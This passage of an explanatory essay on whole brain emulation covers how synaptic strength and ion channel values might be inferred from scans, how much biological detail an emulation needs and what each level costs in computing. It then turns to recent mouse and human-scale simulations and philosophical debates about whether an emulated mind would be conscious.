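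The rule for converting synaptic area into strength has to be worked out separately for flies. *Synaptic counts approximate synaptic contact area in Drosophila* reports that the number of synapses approximates their total area. It also suggests using each partner's share of a neuron's inputs instead of the raw count, because the share stays constant as the neuron grows. *Connectomes*, a 2026 review, calls the relation between count and strength "likely non-linear". If so, a connection with 20 synapses might not be twice as strong as one with 10, although Shiu's model treats it that way.

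It is also unclear how accurate the estimates have to be. According to *How synaptic strength, short-term plasticity, and input synchrony contribute to neuronal spike output*, the inputs to a cortical neuron vary about tenfold in strength, with many weak ones and a few strong ones. In mouse visual cortex, the strongest connections joined neurons with the most similar responses, which suggested that mapping only the strong connections might be enough. But in ferrets, a neuron's response depended on the combined effect of all its active synapses. Small errors across thousands of weak synapses could therefore matter, particularly if they were all overestimates or all underestimates.

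### Estimating a neuron's electrical behaviour from its molecules

Thresholds and gains are harder to read from a scan because they aren't separate objects in the cell. They result from its shape and its ion channels acting together. For one kind of channel, the conductance at any moment is

*G = N × c × o*,

where *N* is the number of channels, *c* is the conductance of a single open channel, and *o* is the fraction that are open. Molecular labels could help to estimate *N*, and laboratories can measure *c* once for each kind of channel. The fraction *o* depends on voltage in ways that laboratories can also measure, but neuromodulators can change it without changing the number of channels.

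With these values for every kind of channel and every part of the cell, a modeller could calculate the threshold. This would require no new theory, but errors could add up. Fournier and colleagues changed each conductance independently, much as random measurement errors would, and the rhythm persisted less often as the changes grew. A modeller might have to measure the channels and then correct the values slightly so that the model cell fired normally.

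Measuring gene expression across many cells is easier than measuring the channels themselves, but less direct. A cell's RNA shows which channels it is preparing to make, and roughly how many. It doesn't show how many have reached the membrane or where they are. Marder's group found that both channel gene expression and the conductances varied two- to sixfold in the same neurons from one crab to another. A cell's type therefore isn't enough to determine its values in an individual animal.

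Marder is also wary of sorting neurons into types by gene expression alone. Many influences can change which genes are active, so researchers could end up with circular arguments about what the types mean. To find a reliable rule for predicting electrical behaviour from gene expression, they would have to measure both in the same cells, then test the rule on other cells. They would also need to repeat the test after perturbing the cells, since two cells can fire alike under normal conditions for different reasons.

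A general principle about the brain's components might reduce the amount of measurement needed. Neurons constantly replace their ion channels and adjust how many they have in response to their own activity. Marder thinks evolution has produced combinations of channels that work together and vary together. If researchers discovered what determines a cell's combination, they could measure a few kinds of channel and calculate the others.

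Knowing only what a circuit is supposed to do would help much less. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, published in 2026, built a set of simulated pyloric circuits with closely matched timing. Across these circuits, seven of the 15 parameters still varied over more than 94% of their allowed range.

### Which values need new rules

The missing values differ in how much determining them depends on measurement. The classification below is a judgement based on the evidence above and in earlier sections.

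| Value | What a scan could supply | What else modellers need |
|---|---|---|
| Number and size of synapses | Both, directly | Mainly faster and cheaper measurement |
| Whether a synapse excites or inhibits | Transmitter and receptors, with molecular labels | Known effects of each receptor, checked in living cells |
| Average synaptic strength | Size of the synapse | The size rule, tested for each kind of connection and species |
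| How strength changes with use | Possibly some of the proteins involved | A new rule linking structure and molecules to these changes |
| Ion channel densities | Counts of labelled channels | Labels for every important channel, and a way to tell which channels work |
| Threshold and gain | Cell shape and channel densities | An accurate cell model, or a new rule based on gene expression |
| Effects of neuromodulators | Locations of receptors | New rules for how each modulator changes the other values |

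The values near the top mostly need measurement, because researchers know what to look for and, at least in some tissue, how to interpret it. They still need rules for how connections change strength with use, how to infer electrical behaviour from genes, and how neuromodulators act, and microscopes cannot supply those rules. Finding them requires a limited kind of new science, in which experiments relate a cell's structure and molecules to what it does when alive.

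Such a rule might not exist for every value. If two neurons looked the same in every feature a scan recorded but behaved differently when alive, no rule could recover the difference from that scan. Researchers would then have to scan for more molecules, or record from the animal before preserving its brain. The crab results suggest that the recording would have to include perturbations, because normal activity can hide the difference.

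## How much biological detail an emulation must contain

The more detail an emulation includes, the more values modellers have to find. A model with one strength per synapse has far fewer values than one that follows every protein in every branch of a neuron. To keep the number manageable, advocates of emulation rely on scale separation, the assumption that details below some level don't matter.

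### When modellers can ignore fine detail

Sandberg and Bostrom give the example of a laser, in which a vast number of atoms interact with an oscillating electromagnetic field. Physicists can predict how the patterns of light grow and fade using equations for the patterns, without tracking each atom. Digital circuits have the same property, so a Commodore emulator can ignore the currents inside the chip. The chip treats each voltage as either high or low, so slight variations make no difference.

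In a turbulent fluid, by contrast, swirls of every size affect one another, so there is no size below which a modeller can safely ignore them. Sandberg and Bostrom say that predicting the large swirls is impossible without simulating the small ones.

The difference can be written in the notation used earlier. Let *x* be the state of some part of the brain at the chosen level, *u* its inputs, and *z* everything finer, such as the positions of single molecules. The part's true rule is

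*x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), z(t))*.

Scale separation holds if modellers can replace *z* with an average, or with random noise, and still predict *x* as well as the brain's own noise allows. If they can't, two brains with identical *x* and *u* may behave quite differently, and no rule that uses only *x* and *u* will be right for both. Modellers could then try a deeper level, but the model might become too big to run before they found one that worked. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation is infeasible if no suitable level exists.

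Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that an emulation might be able to leave out finer detail if a simple rule could replace a synapse's detailed chemistry, or if concentrations could replace individual molecules. They think it less likely that modellers could stop at minicolumns, which are small vertical groups of neurons in the cortex. One reason is a 2008 experiment by Houweling and Brecht, in which stimulating single neurons could influence an animal's sensory decisions. That result counts against averaging over groups of neurons, but it doesn't show that a model must include the detail inside each neuron.

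### The workshop's guesses and the case for molecules

The 2007 workshop's preference for levels 4 to 6, from spiking networks to the chemistry of each part of a cell, came from an informal poll of a small group. Two participants thought a higher-level model might be enough. Two others thought early emulations might have to include protein complexes (levels 8 and 9), although later ones could mostly run at levels 4 and 5 once researchers knew what they could leave out. John Fiala thought capturing an individual would take at least level 4, and capturing everything ion channels and proteins contribute would probably take level 6 or deeper.

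The physicist Richard Jones, a later critic, argues in Soft Machines' *Your mind will not be uploaded* that an emulation must include molecular detail. No two phone processors are identical atom by atom, yet engineers can predict exactly what each will compute because they designed the circuits to have sharp thresholds and tolerate small differences. Nobody designed the brain, so Jones sees no reason to expect a similar "digital abstraction layer" in it. Signals passing through a synapse also change its physical structure.

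Jones adds that ion channels, transmitter release and memory all depend on proteins that change shape in response to their surroundings. A protein can act as a logic gate, because what it does depends on which other molecules have attached to it. He concludes that the molecule is the brain's basic unit of information processing, and that a true simulation would need more computing power than any foreseeable advance could supply.

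In *Reply to Jones on Ems*, published on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson replied that evolution also produces modules, such as organs and specialised cells. Engineers can model muscles and lungs without tracking every molecule in them. A system that processes signals has to keep them separate from most of its other internal activity, so Hanson expects only a small fraction of a neuron's physical details to matter. As supporting evidence, he cites the 200,000 people who already had artificial ears.

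Artificial ears are weaker evidence than he suggests, because their designers knew what an ear is for, while people who copy a piece of cortex may not know what it does. But his comparison with muscles does expose a gap in Jones's argument. Even if proteins do all of the brain's work, the state of each one may not matter. If a patch of membrane has thousands of similar channels, the current through it depends on how many are open, and hardly at all on which ones. Averages are less reliable where there are few molecules, as in the spines on which many synapses sit. Sandberg and Bostrom think modellers might still need only the statistics of what happens there.

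### What each level costs

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the memory and computing speed needed to run a human brain in real time. For comparison, Japan's Fugaku supercomputer can perform more than 400 quadrillion (4 × 10¹⁷) operations per second, according to the University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations is Changing How We* (2025). The last column shows each speed estimate divided by Fugaku's speed.

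| Level | Memory (terabytes) | Operations per second | Number of Fugakus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Groups of neurons | 50 | 10¹⁵ | 0.0025 |
| 4. Spiking neural network | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ | 2.5 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | 10,000 | 10²² | 25,000 |
| 6. Metabolome | 10⁶ | 10²⁵ | 25 million |
| 7. Proteome | 10⁷ | 10²⁶ | 250 million |
| 8. States of protein complexes | 10⁸ | 10²⁷ | 2.5 billion |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | 10⁹ | 10³⁰ | 2.5 trillion |
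| 10. Single molecules | 3.1 × 10¹⁴ | 10⁴³ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |

These figures are rough. The inputs that Sandberg and Bostrom list for level 4 multiply to 10¹⁹ operations per second, not 10¹⁸. Even so, most of the workshop favoured a range, levels 4 to 6, across which the computing needed grows about ten million times.

Most of that increase is in computing power. Going from level 4 to level 5 multiplies the computing power needed by 10,000 but increases the memory by only a quarter, because the computer has to do many more calculations for each synapse-sized piece of neuron, and do them more often. Running the emulation slowly would reduce the computing power needed, but not the memory. At a thousandth of normal speed, level 5 would need 25 Fugakus instead of 25,000, but at level 10 no practical slowdown would be enough.

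### How complicated a single neuron is

The simplest level 4 models treat a neuron as a single point that adds up its inputs. Real neurons receive most of their inputs on branching fibres called dendrites, where signals can interact before they reach the cell body. In 2021 David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London measured how much this matters by training artificial networks to imitate a neuron. *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (Beniaguev, 2023) describes the work.

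They started with a detailed computer model of one large neuron from rat cortex, including its ion channels and the shape of its dendrites. They fed random spikes into its synapses, generated more than 200 hours of simulated activity, and trained networks to predict to the millisecond when the model neuron would fire. They scored each network on how well it separated moments with a spike from moments without one, where guessing would score 0.5 and perfect separation 1. They required a score of at least 0.991.

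A network with a single hidden unit could imitate an integrate-and-fire neuron, but imitating the detailed neuron required a network with five to eight layers. The first network that worked had seven layers, each with 128 channels, and used the previous 153 milliseconds of input.

Much of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, which let more current through when the membrane around them is already active. This makes a synapse's effect depend on the activity of its neighbours. When the team removed these receptors from the model neuron, a network with one hidden layer was enough.

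The earlier network may have needed to be so large partly because its design was a poor choice. Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, imitated the same model neuron with a network designed to work more like a cell, with internal quantities that faded over time as a neuron's voltage and calcium levels do. It reached the same accuracy with about 53,000 parameters, compared with about 10 million for the earlier network. A version that first added up the inputs from neighbouring synapses, as a branch of a dendrite might, needed only about 8,000. Accurate predictions still required 10 to 20 fading quantities, compared with one or two in a typical point neuron.

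The two studies suggest that a point neuron is too simple to reproduce this cell's spikes, but that a much simpler model can replace most of the detailed one. Beniaguev's network ran several orders of magnitude faster than the simulation it copied, which is the kind of shortcut that scale separation should allow. But both teams copied a computer model rather than a living cell, so we can't tell from their results whether anything missing from that model matters.

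They also don't show how accurately an emulation has to reproduce each cell. Shiu and colleagues predicted much of the fly's feeding circuit with point neurons. Sandberg and Bostrom cite a comparison by Eugene Izhikevich, whose own two-variable neuron model reproduced 21 features of real firing patterns with 13 operations per simulated millisecond. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which represents ion channels, reproduced 19 and needed 1,200 operations. But the comparison considered only current flowing into the cell body, so it left out the dendrites, where Beniaguev found most of the complexity.

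### Modulators, glia and learning

An emulation may need to model the chemicals that act between neurons as well as the neurons themselves. By 2008 researchers knew of about ten major transmitters and more than 200 neuromodulators. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated from the number of receptors whose matching chemical was unknown that roughly 50 more remained to be found. They thought an emulation would very likely need these unknown chemicals, and called measuring the effects of all the modulators a sizeable challenge.

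Simulations suggest that dopamine from one release can drift to receptors 20 micrometres away, so a model may need to include the shape of the gaps between cells as well as the cells themselves. Sandberg and Bostrom thought this drift would be only moderately difficult to program, since the scan would already show the gaps. Finding out what the dopamine does to each type of cell it reaches would be harder.

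Glia are the brain's main class of cell besides neurons. Waves of calcium pass through networks of glia, and glial cells can excite or inhibit nearby neurons, although biologists long regarded them as support for neurons. If glial activity carries detailed information, an emulation would have to model each glial cell, which would increase storage at least tenfold. Computing would increase much less, because the waves last for seconds and the computer could update the glial cells less often. Zanichelli and colleagues still list glia among the features whose importance nobody knows, and this uncertainty makes it hard to decide what data to collect first.

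An emulation must also be able to learn. Sandberg and Bostrom think one with fixed synapses would resemble a severely confused person who can't form new memories. Simple learning rules strengthen a synapse when the two neurons fire close together in time. More detailed rules track over 30 substances inside the synapse, and researchers have linked about 200 to changes in synaptic strength. Many of these substances may be backups for the same few functions. If so, the handful of changing quantities per synapse that Sandberg and Bostrom expected would be enough, and learning would add little to the computing resources a level 4 or 5 model needs.

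Other parts of a neuron change besides its synapses. Beniaguev describes experiments by Losonczy and colleagues in which activity altered the ion channels along a whole branch of a dendrite, and he suspects that most ion channels adjust by rules nobody has discovered. Neurons also grow and lose synapses and dendrite tips over hours to months. Lasting changes require neurons to switch genes on or off, and Sandberg and Bostrom didn't know whether a model could reproduce learning without simulating those genes.

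The necessary detail depends partly on how long the emulation has to run. Sandberg and Bostrom think modellers could ignore the growth of new neurons if the emulation only had to be faithful for a few days. A model that leaves out genes could likewise pass an hour-long test, even if it would lose its memories within a week.

### What brains can tolerate

Living brains keep working even though random collisions between molecules affect whether a synapse releases its transmitter and whether a gene switches on. Jones treats this randomness as another reason to simulate molecules, while the Brain Preservation Foundation drew the opposite conclusion, as described earlier. Modellers can imitate random events with a random number generator, provided they get the statistics right.

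Brains can also recover after losing their current activity. People have woken from comas, and some have been revived after nearly drowning in water so cold that their brain activity stopped. They remained the same people. Sandberg and Bostrom conclude that a scan probably doesn't need to capture which neurons were firing, or the momentary levels of calcium and drifting modulators. The emulated person might forget only what happened just before the scan. If this is right, it removes Jones's objection that a map of a dead brain leaves out its electrical state.

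People with spinal injuries can lose the use of much of their body without becoming someone else, so an emulation could probably start with a generic spinal cord. It might then need months of practice to control its body.

This tolerance has limits. Random errors at thousands of synapses tend to cancel out, but a missing neuromodulator or a wrong learning rule would push many cells in the same direction. A brain also survives disturbance partly by correcting for it, for example when neurons adjust their ion channels. A model that left out these corrections might be much more fragile than the brain it came from.

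### Simulations the size of a mammal's brain

Several teams have simulated large parts of mammalian brains, and some have matched the human brain's number of neurons. Izhikevich did so in 2005 with a simulation of 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁵ synapses, which took 50 days on 27 processors to simulate one second. His computers didn't have enough memory to store the wiring, so the program regenerated connections whenever it needed them. A network built this way can't store what an individual has learned.

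Henry Markram's Blue Brain Project included much more biological detail in a much smaller model. In 2015 his team published a simulation of about a third of a cubic millimetre of rat cortex, with around 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses. The team based the cells' shapes and electrical behaviour on laboratory measurements. Software packed the cells together and chose synapses from the places where their branches came close, following statistics from real tissue rather than copying the wiring from a scan.

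A later model from the same line of work, *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry*, covers eight subregions of the cortex that processes touch. The modellers based the behaviour of its synapses on recordings from connected pairs of cells in tissue slices. Where they lacked data, they generalised from other sources, including mice. They used random noise in place of all the excitatory input that this area normally gets from the rest of the brain. They adjusted the model until its activity resembled that of a living animal, then used it to recreate five laboratory experiments. They had used two of these experiments to make the adjustments, so only three were independent tests.

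The Human Brain Project was meant to extend Markram's approach to a whole human brain. After the protests described earlier, it moved towards building shared databases and computing tools, and it ended in 2023 without simulating a whole human brain.

In November 2025 a team led by Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute and Tadashi Yamazaki of the University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo announced a model of the entire mouse cortex, running on the Fugaku supercomputer. It has almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses in 86 connected regions. The program calculates how electrical signals travel along each neuron's branches, so the model is roughly level 5.

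The biological data came from two Allen Institute collections, one on cell types and the other on connections between regions. Both combine data from many mice. Neither lists the synapses of any one animal, so the modellers had to generate the individual connections from general patterns. In the University of Electro-Communications announcement, Yamazaki calls the result "only the first step". Arkhipov also co-wrote Zanichelli's report, which describes emulation of mice and humans as still at the proof-of-concept stage.

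The largest recent simulations use simpler neurons. Researchers at Jülich in Germany have been preparing spiking networks the size of the human cerebral cortex, with about 20 billion neurons, for JUPITER, Europe's first computer to reach 10¹⁸ operations per second. That speed matches Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for a level 4 human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues describe human-scale simulations of this kind as feasibility tests. The simulations show that software can divide a network among thousands of processors and pass spikes between them quickly enough. No one has a human wiring diagram to load into such a simulation.

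In all of these models, the modellers chose the connections to fit averages or general rules. Suppose one mouse has learned to fear a tone and another hasn't. The Fugaku model represents both equally well, because nothing in it came from either animal's synapses. By Sandberg and Bostrom's grades of success, it could be at most a functional emulation of the cortex, with the right general kind of activity. To represent an individual mouse, the modellers would have to replace the model's 26 billion synapses with ones measured in that mouse, and a faster computer can't supply those measurements.

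Computing is no longer the main obstacle to a simple model of the mouse brain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating the whole brain would need about 10¹⁴ operations per second and one to two terabytes of memory, if each neuron had no more than five compartments. The Fugaku supercomputer is about 4,000 times faster than that.

### Finding the right level by trial

Researchers may be able to find the right level of detail without a theory that predicts it. Sandberg and Bostrom propose building one "gold standard" model at the finest resolution possible, then simplifying it step by step until its behaviour noticeably changes. If replacing protein concentrations with a simple learning rule makes no difference, modellers can leave the proteins out of the next model.

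Researchers could test in flies whether metabolites or proteins matter, even though nobody could run a human model at those levels of detail. If the computing a model needs rises in proportion to its number of synapses, a model built from the male fly map, which has 125 million connections, should need about one eight-millionth as much as a model of a human brain. By the estimates in the table, a level 6 model of a fly would then take about 10¹⁸ operations per second and a level 7 model about 10¹⁹. A computer like JUPITER could run the first in real time and the second at roughly a tenth of normal speed.

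To test how much detail an emulation needs, researchers would first need the data, and nobody has measured the concentrations of hundreds of proteins throughout a fly's brain. They would also need component models for every level of detail they tested. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest practising on simulated tissue as well. A program called NETMORPH can grow realistic neurons and connections in a computer, which researchers can slice and reconstruct as if they were real. Since they know the true network, they can see exactly what their methods missed.

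Leaving out one detail at a time could also mislead researchers. If two mechanisms do the same job, the model will still work if either one is removed, and researchers might wrongly conclude that it needs neither. They would have to test removing combinations too, and some idea of what each mechanism does would help them choose which combinations to test.

A level of detail that works for a fly might fail for a human. Flies live for weeks, while people keep memories for decades, so slow processes that a fly model can ignore might be essential in a human one. Human neurons may also be harder to simplify. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* used Beniaguev's method to compare models of rat and human cells from the upper layers of the cortex. Networks of every depth tested imitated the human cell less accurately than the rat cell, which the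 researchers attributed to the human cell's larger dendrites and the stronger effects of its NMDA receptors.

A finding that a fly model needs a certain kind of biological detail would carry over to mammals better than a finding that it doesn't. The first would give researchers good reason to look for the same detail in mammals. After the second, they would still have to check in fish and mice, and then in samples of living human tissue. If larger brains need progressively more detail, the fly model's success would be little help in estimating the resources needed to emulate a person.

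## Whether copying a mind requires a theory of consciousness

The tests of emulation described so far compare a model's activity and behaviour with a brain's, so none of them would show whether the model feels anything. Sandberg and Bostrom accepted the same limit, and set aside their criteria of social role, mind and personal identity because of the "complexities and conceptual issues of consciousness". They thought the claim that an emulation could do a person's job, or even pass for that person, required no strong metaphysical assumption. Only the claim that it would have a mind depends on multiple realizability.

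In *Everything and More*, Mandelbaum argues that advocates of emulation can't easily put consciousness aside, because doubts about it undermine their claim that they can copy a brain without understanding it.

### Mandelbaum's dilemma

1. Emulation is attractive because researchers could copy a brain without first understanding all of it.
2. The most practical thing to copy is the connectome. Copying it would reproduce the mind only if the mind consists of functions that the connectome determines.
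3. Two of the three main theories of consciousness allow a functional copy of a brain to be conscious. The third, the biological theory, does not.
4. Chemicals that a connectome leaves out change people's moods, energy and motivation, so the connectome doesn't determine everything about the mind.
5. We must therefore either accept the biological theory or conclude that the mind's functions depend on events below the level of neurons.
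6. If the biological theory is true, no computer copy will be conscious. If the functions lie below the level of neurons, researchers will have to learn and upload far more than the wiring. Emulation loses its advantage either way.

The theories in step 3 are attempts to explain phenomenal consciousness, which is what it feels like to see green or be in pain. According to the higher-order thought theory, a mental state becomes conscious when the person has another thought about it. According to the global workspace theory, a state is conscious when it is available to many mental processes at once, such as reasoning, speech and movement. Both theories define consciousness by what a state does, so a computer whose states did the same things could be conscious.

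The philosopher Ned Block defends the biological theory, which holds that consciousness arises as information passes between electrical and chemical forms, and that the brain's own machinery is essential. Part of his case comes from a 1960 experiment in which the psychologist George Sperling briefly showed people three rows of four letters. If a cue pointed to one row after the letters had vanished, people could report three or four letters from it, whichever row it was. Without a cue, they could report only three or four letters in total. Block infers that people consciously see all twelve letters although most never become available for report, which would mean that being conscious is not the same as being available.

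Other philosophers interpret the experiment differently. Even on Block's interpretation, the experiment doesn't show that consciousness needs biology, because a functional theory could tie consciousness to processing within the visual system instead of to availability. Mandelbaum says only that the biological theory remains a serious possibility.

The evidence for step 4 is stronger. Drugs can quickly make people sleepy, calm or excited, probably without changing any of the brain's connections. Many antidepressants act on serotonin, and hormones such as testosterone and cortisol affect aggression. Mandelbaum imagines an energetic person whose connectome, once uploaded, behaves like a "sickly sloth".

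### Wiring alone, or emulation as such

The argument from chemistry counts against copying only the wiring, which few advocates of emulation propose. Sandberg and Bostrom's levels 5 and 6 already include this kind of chemistry. In *J. Phil. Critique of Ems*, Robin Hanson replied that every discussion of emulation he had seen in over three decades considered how much detail inside neurons a model would need. He said nearly everyone had expected that the pattern of connections would not be enough.

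Mandelbaum calls the second option in his dilemma "subneural functionalism", and most participants in the 2007 workshop would probably have accepted it. He thinks it destroys the project's appeal, because the lower the level at which the mind's functions lie, the more researchers will need to know. They would certainly need more measurements, more component models and much more computing power, but not necessarily a better understanding of the whole brain. As noted earlier, finer models tend to need more data but less understanding. Laboratories can study how a serotonin receptor changes a neuron's firing, for example, without knowing how the brain produces contentment.

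Mandelbaum is right that copying a brain molecule for molecule would be hopeless for the foreseeable future. But the effects of drugs don't show that such a copy is necessary, since a model might represent serotonin by its concentration in each small region. The philosopher David Chalmers gave a similar answer to the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield, who had argued that uploading would be very difficult because neurons constantly adapt. He agreed that a simulation would need to include the relevant biochemistry, but called this a difference in degree, not in kind.

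The chemistry doesn't favour the biological theory over a functional one either. If a drug calms someone by changing how their neurons respond, a model that includes the change should also behave more calmly. But the drug's effect on the person doesn't show whether the model would feel calm, which is the original question about consciousness.

The abstract of Mandelbaum's *Everything and More* goes further and concludes that emulation is no more compelling than any other distant route to superintelligence. Hanson points out that the paper never examines the other routes.

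### Whether an upload would want anything

Mandelbaum also doubts that an upload without feelings would be useful. Wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, so an upload that felt nothing might have no desires. It might have no beliefs either, since many philosophers think a state is a belief partly because of how it combines with desires to produce action. Nobody would know how to motivate such an upload. To make it do anything, researchers would have to study its workings in detail, and that would take another conceptual breakthrough.

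Hanson answered that an emulation, by definition, responds to any input as the original person would, so employers could train, pay and supervise it like anyone else. They already do this without knowing whether their employees' motivations are "real" or "fake". A commenter on the post, who had studied under Mandelbaum, objected that Hanson had misread him and that Mandelbaum meant a copy of the wiring alone. Such a copy would lack the dispositions to seek some things and avoid others, so it would behave differently from the original, as the sloth does.

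The two sides describe different copies. A copy of the wiring alone might well lack drive, but anyone could observe that failure of emulation. Shiu's fly model, for example, leaves out hunger. Modellers could correct this by measuring how hunger signals change the feeding circuit, without having to decide whether flies feel hungry.

A complete functional copy would ask for a break, lose interest in dull work and try harder for a reward, just as the original would. It would do nothing only if feelings affected behaviour in some way that its model of the brain's physical processes didn't capture. If feelings act through events in neurons, and the model reproduces those events, it will also reproduce their effects. If some of those events are impossible to compute, the emulation will behave visibly differently from the original. Its builders could find out which is the case by comparing it with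 the brain.

A lack of feeling wouldn't make a complete copy less useful to an employer, but it would matter a great deal to someone who hoped to survive by uploading and to anyone deciding how to treat the copy.

### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

The best-known argument that a computer copy would be conscious starts from a living brain. In *Mind Uploading* (2014), an excerpt from his 2010 article, Chalmers imagines tiny devices that each learn how one neuron responds to its inputs and then replace it. The devices also reproduce other cells and the smaller parts of neurons where these matter, and eventually no biological neurons remain.

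Each replacement does exactly what the original neuron did, so the person behaves as before and continues to say that they are conscious. Chalmers considers three things that could happen to their experience:

- **It disappears suddenly.** A rich conscious life would then depend on a single neuron. If engineers replaced that neuron piece by piece, it might depend on a single piece, which seems extremely unlikely.
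- **It fades gradually.** Halfway through, the person might see only dull pink while sincerely describing a bright red. They would reason normally and yet be badly mistaken about their own experience.
- **It stays the same.** Chalmers finds this by far the most plausible.

Chalmers concludes that any system with the same pattern of cause and effect has the same conscious states, whatever its material. Simulations don't preserve every property of the original; a simulated rainstorm isn't wet, for example. But Chalmers thinks they preserve consciousness, just as a simulated computer is still a computer. He adds that nobody knows how silicon could be conscious, and that the same is true of neurons.

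The argument assumes that artificial parts can do everything the originals do, so it can't show that emulation is possible or support a copy that leaves out important chemistry.

In *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen (2024) notes Block's objection to the claim that nothing is wrong with the half-replaced person. If their experience has faded and they can't tell, their ability to observe their own mind has failed. Chalmers says it hasn't, because every part still performs its function. But he is assuming that a mind is healthy whenever its functions are intact, which is close to what he is trying to prove.

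Mogensen proposes a way for experience to end without fading or suddenly disappearing. Suppose that seeing a basketball game simply is a particular pattern of activity across a living brain. As silicon replaces neurons, the pattern continues, but it gradually becomes unclear whether it still counts as brain activity. No single replacement ends the experience, just as no single lost hair makes a man bald. Halfway through, there is no definite answer to whether the person has the original experience or none at all, which is different from having a dimmer experience and failing to notice.

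This avoids both of the results that Chalmers considers implausible, but it allows cases where there is no fact about whether someone is in pain, which is hard to make sense of. Many philosophers, including Chalmers, doubt that consciousness can have borderline cases. Mogensen says the greatest weakness of his reply is its assumption that each experience is a pattern involving the brain as a whole. He concludes only that we should be less confident that machines very unlike us could be conscious.

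### An objection to the computer, not the model

Someone might accept that artificial neurons would preserve consciousness but deny that a program could. In Chalmers's thought experiment, the replacements for neurons can be circuits inside the head or processes on a distant computer. Piccinini (2018), in *Non-Computational Functionalism*, points out that consciousness could depend on functions that aren't wholly computational. Supporters of neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory make a more specific objection.

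Integrated information theory ties consciousness to the physical cause-and-effect structure of a system. Φ (phi) measures how much the system as a whole constrains its own past and future states, beyond what its separate parts account for. If signals pass through a network in only one direction, Φ is zero, even if the network gives the same outputs as one with feedback. The cortex has a lot of feedback, so its Φ should be high.

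In *Consciousness* (2015), Tononi and Christof Koch considered a computer that simulates every neuron and synapse in the relevant parts of a brain. Because each transistor in an ordinary computer connects directly to only a few others, they suspected that the machine would amount to many tiny systems with very low Φ, whatever program it ran. They drew a comparison with astrophysics, where simulating a giant star doesn't bend space around the computer.

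In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) analysed pairs of small systems made of simple on-off units, in which one system was a basic computer that simulated the other perfectly. According to integrated information theory, the two could differ in experience while performing the same function. This result is a consequence of the theory and isn't evidence that the theory is true.

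According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), the theory implies that a silicon brain would be conscious in the same sense as a person if its physical causal structure were similar enough to a natural brain's. Engineers could use the same scan and component models, but they would have to build hardware with brain-like physical connections instead of running a program on an ordinary computer.

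Some evidence from people supports the theory. When researchers apply a magnetic pulse to the cortex of someone who is awake, electrodes on the scalp record a complex, widespread response. In deep sleep or under anaesthesia, the response stays local or becomes uniform. Tononi and Koch report that a measure based on this difference falls in every kind of unconsciousness tested. But a faithful emulation should give the same complex response to a simulated pulse, so this measure can't settle whether the emulation is conscious.

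In *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, Shanahan (2015) uses gradual replacement to argue against Tononi's integrated information theory. He imagines that someone secretly replaces Tononi's own neurons with a digital simulation. The resulting "Twin Tononi" still defends the theory and insists that he is conscious. When he learns of the replacement, he must either deny his own consciousness or abandon his view that digital computers cannot be conscious. The real Tononi would have to say that his twin is wrong about being conscious. Yet the same chain of causes leads both men to say they are conscious, and neither has measured his own Φ. Shanahan asks why the claim should count as knowledge in one case and not the other.

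Supporters of the theory can answer part of Chalmers's argument because they accept that experience can change abruptly. Tononi and Koch predict that if communication between the two halves of a brain slowly weakened, one conscious mind would at some point split into two after a tiny further loss. Supporters can therefore accept that a small replacement could have a large effect.

### Building a mind and knowing that it has experiences

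Disputes about consciousness would barely affect most of the work of building an emulation. Suppose one neuroscientist holds the global workspace theory, another the biological theory and a third integrated information theory. They could agree on the strength of every synapse, the rule for every type of neuron and everything the finished emulation will say, but they would still disagree about whether it feels anything. Comparing its activity with the original brain's wouldn't settle the question, because all three expect the two to match. A theory of consciousness would affect the design only if the builders wanted the copy to be conscious and the theory implied that they needed particular hardware.

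Sandberg and Bostrom thought that enough apparent success with emulation would be persuasive evidence for multiple realizability. That is reasonable for memory and reasoning, because having either ability mostly means performing its function. It is less convincing for experience, because someone who holds the biological theory can expect an unconscious copy to perform just as well.

The emulation's own testimony has the same weakness. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving bodies or brains for possible revival, quotes a respondent who said that a faithful copy of someone enthusiastic about surviving as an emulation would remain enthusiastic "by definition". Similarly, a faithful copy of someone who says they are conscious would also say it was conscious.

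As Chalmers notes, we have no "consciousness meter". Hanson says we can't even imagine what further data could settle the matter. If he is right, better microscopes or more recordings would not supply the missing theory. Chalmers expects most people to stop doubting once their friends and relatives have had parts of their brains replaced and behave normally. His prediction is plausible, but it doesn't show that those people will be right.

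Even an accepted theory of consciousness might not solve the separate problem of personal identity. Chalmers imagines uploading Dave without destroying his brain. There would then be two conscious beings, and it seems natural to say that the biological one is Dave and the digital one is a copy. If so, it is hard to see why destroying the biological one would turn the copy into Dave. One reply is that a person survives as whatever continues them most closely, but then Dave's survival as an upload depends on what happens to a different body. Chalmers is inclined to think people could survive destructive uploading, but is unsure enough that he would hesitate to try it.

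People may have to decide how to treat an emulation long before anyone resolves these questions. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) discusses an imaginary emulation called Emma, who shows many of the proposed signs of consciousness. It argues that she would deserve serious moral consideration even if science never conclusively rules out the view that consciousness requires biology, and that it would be wrong to expose her to a high risk of harm on the assumption that she feels nothing. A realistic chance that she can suffer is enough to justify this caution, even without a settled theory. The same reasoning could apply to early, faulty emulations, which might be in distress without being able to report it.

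## How the comparison with AI built from scratch has held up

As part of the case for emulation, Sandberg and Bostrom wrote in 2008 that it had a well-defined goal, whereas AI had no "clear metric of how far we are from success". Planners could estimate how many microscopes they would need to scan a brain, but nobody could make a similar estimate of the ideas AI still lacked.

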